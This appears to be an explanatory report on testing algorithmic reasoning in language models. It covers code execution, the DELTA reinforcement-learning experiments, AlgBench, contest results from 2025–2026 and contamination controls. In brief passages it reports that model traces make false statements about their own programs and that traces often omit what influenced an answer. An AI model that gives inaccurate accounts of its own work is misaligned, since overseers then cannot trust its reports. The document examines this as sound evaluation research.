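### Reasoning in language, simulating code and running it

When a model does better with a programming tool, code may be a clearer way to express the method, or the computer may be better than the model at carrying it out. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these explanations by testing three approaches on 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting, dynamic programming and graph problems. The table shows averages over six models.

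| Who writes and executes the method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in ordinary language | 17.21% |
| The model writes a program and works through it in text | 17.37% |
| The model writes the same program and a computer runs it | 48.84% |

Writing the method as code made no measurable difference by itself, but running the code added 31.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 29.2 to 33.7).

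In 33.08% of the cases compared, the model's program gave the right answer when run, but the model did not reach it when working through the program itself. Both were right in another 15.76%. The models therefore reached the right answer for only about a third of their own programs that worked (15.76 / 48.84).

In another 1.61% of cases, the model answered correctly although its program did not give the right answer when run. The model can't simply have carried out the program as written. It may have corrected a bug or found the answer another way, so the program was at best a partial account of how the model reached its answer.

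Most of the six models were small or already old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x22B, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's best models. Stronger models also do better when they can run code. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models solved 88% of very deep reasoning problems when they could run code and 1% when they could not.

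### When a failure counts against understanding

A failure on a long task is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand the algorithm, because errors can accumulate over many steps. A model that goes wrong at move 100 of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi may still know the method. Failure on a short task is stronger evidence. A model that can't solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, has a problem with the rules or with finding a solution.

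The pattern of mistakes also helps distinguish a misunderstood task from occasional slips. Suppose the record of smallest endings is 2, 5, 6 and the next number is 5. For a strictly increasing subsequence, the new 5 replaces the old 5 and the record stays the same. A model that instead replaces the 6, leaving 2, 5, 5, has applied the rule for subsequences that allow equal neighbours. If it does this whenever a number repeats, even in lists of six numbers, it has misunderstood the task. Occasional slips at unrelated places in a list of 500 don't show the same misunderstanding, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per update and independent errors would get every update right on only 61% of such lists.

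However, repeated mistakes at the same place aren't always misunderstandings. The models that miscounted checkers did so consistently on certain boards, even though they had usually chosen the right move. The researcher should therefore look at what went wrong and check whether labelling the items removes the mistake.

For the running example, a researcher could ask the model for the full record after every number, on lists of 6, 50 and 500. A program can check each update, as in the maze and arithmetic studies. At the first mistake, the researcher restores the correct record and asks for that update alone. If the model now gets it right, the length of the task probably caused the mistake. If it makes the same mistake on the isolated update and in short lists, it probably has the rule wrong.

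A correct program is better evidence of understanding when the task has been changed slightly, for instance to allow equal neighbours. If a model can write such a program but makes mistakes when working through a long list, its plan deserves more trust than any long calculation in its trace.

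## Testing whether a learned algorithm transfers to new problems

A model may solve a new problem because it has learned the algorithm, or because the problem is close enough to an old one for a memorised program to work. How much we can infer from a success depends on what is new in the problem and what the model saw in training.

### Four ways a problem can be new

The table shows four changes to the longest increasing subsequence problem.

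| What is new | Changed version | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Input size | The limit on n rises from 2,000 to 200,000 | Replace the double loop with a faster method |
| Wording | A hiker passes huts in a fixed order and wants to sleep at as many as possible, each higher than the last | Recognise the same task |
| Combination | The numbers lie along branching roads, and the program must give the answer for the route to every junction | Combine binary search with a depth-first search that undoes its changes when it turns back |
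| Method | Each item has two numbers, and both must increase | Find another method, because neither of the endings (3, 8) and (5, 2) is smaller than the other |

A longer list is a challenge only if the program becomes too slow or the model carries out the steps itself, as the small maze and arithmetic models did.

Whether a method is new to a model depends on the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. The version with two numbers has a known solution, which is probably in a large model's training data. Researchers usually have to invent a task to be sure it is new.

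### DELTA: training on problems the model had never solved

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new methods or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. To test this, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of coding problems grouped into families. Each family is a template whose details a generator can vary.

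Fourteen of the families come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured cells. One kind of node removes the first cell and sends the robot along a path that depends on the cell's colour, and another adds a cell to the end of the tape. The researchers invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions.

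The main experiment used a family of problems called HAS, in which the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red (BRRR). The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each. If it was tested on all 100 test problems, its true success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,300.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can't teach a model to solve problems on which all its sampled attempts fail. It samples 16 attempts at a problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If only one attempt succeeds, its reward is 1 and the average is 1/16, so training reinforces that attempt. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

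Sun and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. Improvement stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They then switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly. The final model solved essentially all new problems from the same family.

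They call the sudden rise "grokking", a term usually used for a model that memorises its training examples and only much later generalises. Here, though, the model also failed on the training problems until the rise began. The same pattern appeared with a second model, Nemotron-14B, and on another Manufactoria family.

The recipe did not work on the harder PREPEND family, where the factory has to put a sequence at the front of the tape although its nodes can add cells only at the end. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all.

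Training on easier families could replace the first stage, but only if they were related to the target family, HAS. After some basic problems, one version of the model practised matching patterns, while another practised comparing binary numbers, which was about equally difficult. The first version went on to master HAS, but the second stayed at a low success rate. This suggests that the model transferred a skill specific to recognising sequences, not a general skill at building factories.

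### What changed in the model's traces

Sun and colleagues published one trace from before training and part of one from after training for the BRRR problem. In both, the model plans a finite-state machine, a standard method in which each state records how much of the sequence has appeared. The model handles a next colour that doesn't fit differently in the two traces.

| Matched so far | Next colour | Before training | After training |
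|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | R | Reject | Keep looking |
| B | B | Reject | Keep the new B |
| BR | B | Reject | Go back to B |
| BRR | B | Reject | Go back to B |

The first factory would accept only tapes that begin with BRRR, which is an easier problem. The program also leaves out the type of each node, which the language requires.

A search for algorithm names would find the same method in both traces. In this example, training taught the model to handle partial matches and write valid programs, but it did not introduce the idea of a state machine. This is a large practical gain, though a weaker result than discovering a new algorithm. One pair of traces can't show what changed on other problems.

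Both traces also contain false statements about their own programs. The first lists BBRRR as accepted in a table of checks, but its program rejects that tape at the second B. According to the second trace, a tape with a single R keeps returning the robot to the start because the next cell is always R. The factory actually removes the R, and the robot then circles with an empty tape. The trace's conclusion that the factory rejects the tape is still correct.

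### How far the training transferred

Sun and colleagues tested transfer with BouncingSim, in which a program predicts the positions of objects that bounce inside containers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 basic problems from six families, such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity. The success rate on these problems jumped to about 70% around step 200.

| Test problems | Solved after training |
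|---|---|
| Same families, basic level | 70–85% |
| Same families, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same families, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same families, hard level | Under 10% |
| New combinations of two families | 60–70% |
| Periodic motion | Near zero |

The easy level is already harder than the training problems. Higher levels have faster objects and tighter containers, which cause more collisions. A small error in one collision changes the next, so a program with the right method can still end up far from the right position. The harder levels also add new features, such as tilted gravity, so the decline doesn't come from larger numbers alone.

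The combinations included moving containers with gravity, and several containers with several objects. The model had solved almost none of them before training. Sun and colleagues think the model succeeds by merging parts of simulation programs, which is easier than inventing a new line of reasoning. The model may instead have learned to write one general simulator that reads each object's motion from the problem. Comparing the programs it writes for single features with those it writes for combinations would help distinguish these explanations.

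In the periodic problems, an object bounces back and forth between two rotating polygons with the same centre. The motion repeats if the polygons turn by a whole number of sides during each flight:

ω × t = k × 2π/n

Here ω is the rotation speed, t is the time of one flight, n is the number of sides and k is a whole number. For instance, two squares could make a quarter turn per flight, so the object always meets a wall head-on.

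The near-zero score is weak evidence about whether the model can invent methods. The researchers interpret it as a failure to find a qualitatively different solution, but an accurate general simulator should also handle periodic motion, since the physics is the same. The model may instead have failed because its simulators were inaccurate over many bounces or didn't suit the unfamiliar layout.

### AlgBench: one named algorithm per problem

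AlgBench, from a separate team, covers many more algorithms but includes no training. Henan Sun and colleagues tested 25 models on its problems, with prompts that named the algorithm to use. The models could not run code, so they had to carry out the algorithm in text, within 32,000 tokens, and return the resulting numbers.

One question asks how many ways eight students can be arranged in rows of six, one and one so that heights decrease along each row and from back to front. The model must use dynamic programming, for example by placing the students from tallest to shortest and storing the number of ways to reach each set of filled places. The answer is 21 if the row of six is at the back. The published question puts that row at the front, which leaves only one arrangement if the rows line up on the left, so the wording may be a mistake.

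The table shows the scores of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Group | Examples | Average | Range across algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | Recursion, simple searches | 92% | 87–97% |
| Ordered data | Binary search, running totals | 88% | 77–93% |
| Graph structure | Matching, network flow | 70% | 58–90% |
| Local optimisation | Greedy methods, shortest paths from one point | 69% | 51–78% |
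| Global optimisation | Dynamic programming | 49% | 18–65% |
| Search guided by estimates | A* | 49% | 39–58% |

The scores overlap widely, which the averages do not show. The model scored 51% on greedy problems, the simplest kind of local optimisation, and 65% on interval dynamic programming, which builds answers for longer stretches of a list from the answers for shorter ones.

Some scores are hard to explain by understanding alone. On dynamic programming over trees, the nine leading models scored between 12% and 22%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 30%. On difference arrays, a simple trick for adding a number to every item in a stretch of a list, six of the nine scored 48–50%, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Grok 4 scored above 90%. Perhaps about half of the difference-array problems share an obstacle, such as a very long calculation, that has little to do with knowing the trick.

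### When a model uses a different method

Henan Sun and colleagues also sorted errors into types. One type, "instruction-inconsistent algorithm", covers traces that use a method other than the one in the prompt, even if that method is valid. The model might try every possibility, apply a formula, guess or refuse to work through the steps.

The student question has such a formula if the long row is at the back. The tallest student must stand in the back corner, and any two of the other seven can stand in the column in front, so there are 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 arrangements. A model that gives this argument solves the problem without dynamic programming.

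The researchers looked for this error only in responses with wrong answers, so a model that used a formula instead of dynamic programming and got 21 would still pass a test of dynamic programming. The scores therefore don't show how often models used the requested algorithm. Measuring that would require reading the traces of correct answers too. Two language models sorted the responses, and the researchers report no comparison with human labels.

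Another error type, "strategic over-exploration", occurs when a model sets up a correct dynamic program and then abandons it to look for something better. Henan Sun and colleagues found this relatively often in problems that require global optimisation. In their example, the model writes down a recurrence for choosing contestants, then continues, "Wait, maybe there is a better solution." But the published recurrence contains two quantities, m and n, that its stored values don't include, so reconsidering it may have been sensible.

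To explain why models change course, they measured the entropy of each token, which is high when the model is unsure what to write next:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The entropy H is about 0.06 if one token has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and about 0.69 if the two are equally likely. Low-entropy tokens such as digits and brackets often appeared near words like "wait" and "but". The researchers conclude that having to write such predictable tokens leads models to abandon the method, because current training favours uncertainty. But a worked dynamic program is full of digits and brackets, so they would appear near almost any word. To test their explanation, the researchers would need to compare these passages with ones where the model kept to its plan.

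### Is training on problems to blame?

Henan Sun and colleagues blame the low scores on training that uses problems and rewards without teaching the ideas behind an algorithm. For example, dynamic programming works only if the best answer contains the best answers to smaller problems, and if the stored values include everything relevant from earlier steps. These conditions don't appear in a finished solution, so they argue that models can't learn to construct such solutions themselves.

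Their two main pieces of evidence are the low scores on global optimisation and the small benefit of larger models there. But in their own results, the Qwen3 average for this group rises from 25% with 4 billion parameters to 39% with 235 billion. This gain of 14 percentage points is smaller than the 34 points for graph structure, but larger than the gains for the two easiest groups, which had less room to improve.

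If models had failed to learn the idea of dynamic programming, they should also struggle to write programs that use it. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* reports a 60% pass rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on dynamic programming, close to its 60–69% on the other problem types. The evidence is limited because the problems are old enough to have been in the training data and each program was run on at most three tests. Still, the result fits the simpler explanation that dynamic programming takes many steps to carry out by hand.

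DELTA is also evidence against the strong version of the claim. Its models received only problems and rewards and were not taught about state machines or simulation, yet they learned to write programs that worked on new problems and combinations.

In a direct test, researchers would train two copies of one model on the same problems with the same amount of computing. One copy would also receive explanations of when and why each algorithm works. Both would then write programs for new problems, and a computer would run them. AlgBench does not include this experiment, and its developers consider the problem set too small for training.

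### What olympiad medallists found in 2025

*LiveCodeBench Pro* gave a different picture of dynamic programming in June 2025. Medallists from programming olympiads sorted its 584 contest problems by the kind of thinking they require:

- **Knowledge:** the contestant needs a known technique, such as a fast method for comparing a short text with every part of a longer one.
- **Logic:** the contestant has to derive a solution step by step, as in most dynamic programming.
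- **Observation:** the solution is short once the contestant spots a pattern. In one game, the result for a row of n cells repeats every 34 cells once n reaches 100.

Models did best on knowledge and logic problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level on only three topics, including dynamic programming. Most models had ratings below 1500 on greedy problems, games and other tasks that depend on an observation. The researchers suggest that models can reuse templates from their training data for knowledge and logic problems, but not for observation problems.

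The best model solved 83% of easy problems, 53% of medium ones and none of the hard ones, which have ratings above 3000. In the Elo system, a contestant with rating r solves a problem with rating d with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

The model's overall rating was 2116, which implies a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Its score of zero at the hard level is therefore expected from its rating, and is not evidence of a separate barrier there.

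### Contest programming in late 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI system beat every human finalist in the algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, solving all five problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives its score as 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The system solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

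This result also undermines the idea that models are limited to familiar templates. The contestant Psyho, cited by The Decoder, says AtCoder's final problems require a lot of thought but little code. That resembles the kind of problem models did worst on in 2025. The system had no internet access and needed about three hours to solve one of the two hardest problems.

In August, NVIDIA researchers ran a system on the problems of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) before the problems were made public. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system, which was not an official entrant, scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' time and submission limits. The human champion, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27 (People's Daily Online, *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad*,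 2026).

Models with downloadable weights also perform well. In tests by Ficek and colleagues, GLM 5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems with a single program each. They don't break this figure down by difficulty, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 results.

Contest scores usually measure a model together with a search procedure. The general version of NVIDIA's system works in five rounds. In each round, it writes up to 200 programs, submits 10 different ones and uses their scores to guide the next round. On the 2025 IOI problems, this raised the larger model's score to 502, from 304 with single attempts.

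NVIDIA's smaller model improved from 130 to 280 points on the 2025 problems after imitating traces by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and reinforcement learning added only 11 more points. Unlike the DELTA model, it may have learned most of its new methods from another model's worked examples.

### How prior exposure can look like transfer

Training data often includes old contest problems, editorials and accepted programs, so a memorised solution can look like transfer. A model can also benefit from a near-duplicate of the test problem, or from a discussion that mentions only the main idea.

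The strongest control is to use problems that did not exist when training ended. LiveCodeBench Pro collected problems during live contests, before solutions appeared online. The 2026 IOI run offers similar protection. For earlier contests, Ficek and colleagues removed the test problems and close matches from their training data, but they started from existing models and used traces from another model, and any of these models might have seen the problems. On the 2026 problems, which none of the models could have seen, a specially adapted version of the system scored higher than the general version had on the 2025 problems. Prior exposure therefore can't be the main reason for its performance.

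A new problem can still resemble an old one. AlgBench's developers describe their problems as original, but its student question closely resembles an older contest problem called *Mr. Young's Picture Permutations*. Checking whether a problem is new therefore requires searching for similar problems as well as exact copies.

Generated variants are useful when there are too few new contests to test on. Besides its invented tasks, DELTA includes variants of real contest problems in five families. An expert proposes changes that keep the main solution the same, and a language model rewrites the result in up to 20 settings. In one case, adding up numbers in groups becomes adding up the scores of student clubs. A slow but reliable program supplies the correct answers for small tests, and large tests rule out slow solutions.

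A lower score on variants doesn't prove that the model memorised the originals, because a new story may be longer or less clear. Testing human contestants on both versions would show whether the rewording made the problem harder.

Researchers can also compare problems published before and after a model's training cut-off, the date of its latest training data. Later problems may simply be harder, so it helps to include a second model whose training data is recent enough to cover both sets:

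effect of exposure = (old − new for model A) − (old − new for model B)

Suppose model A solves 70% of the old problems and 50% of the new ones, while model B solves 76% and 70%. Model A's score falls by 20 points and model B's by 6, which suggests exposure accounts for about 14 points of model A's score on the old problems. This assumes the new problems are harder by the same amount for both models. The method also depends on reliable cut-off dates, which developers don't always publish.

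### What a trace adds to the score

A trace can show why a model failed on a variant of a problem. For example, a model may solve the longest increasing subsequence problem but fail on the variant that allows equal neighbours. If it restates the task as "strictly increasing" in its trace, it has probably fallen back on the familiar version. If it states that equal numbers count and then replaces the wrong entry, it interpreted the change correctly but did not adapt the algorithm. Both failures get the same score, but only the first is a reason to check how the model reads the problem.

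A model that names the original contest and recalls its editorial in its trace has almost certainly seen the problem or a discussion of it. The absence of such a remark is only weak evidence that the model hasn't, since the hint experiments found that traces often leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers therefore still need to test the model on a variant of the problem that a memorised program would fail.

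When a model solves a problem after many attempts, someone who reads only the successful trace could mistake a lucky guess for an insight. On LiveCodeBench Pro, o4-mini's rating at its medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt per problem to 2334 with ten. Some of the largest gains were on games and greedy problems, where contestants can often guess a pattern without proving it. Reading the failed attempts as well would show whether the model had a reason for its choice or was trying one pattern after another.

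A trace that differs from the official solution may contain a better one. Sakana AI reports that its agent won an AtCoder optimisation contest, ahead of 804 people, with a new algorithm that outperformed the one the organisers intended.
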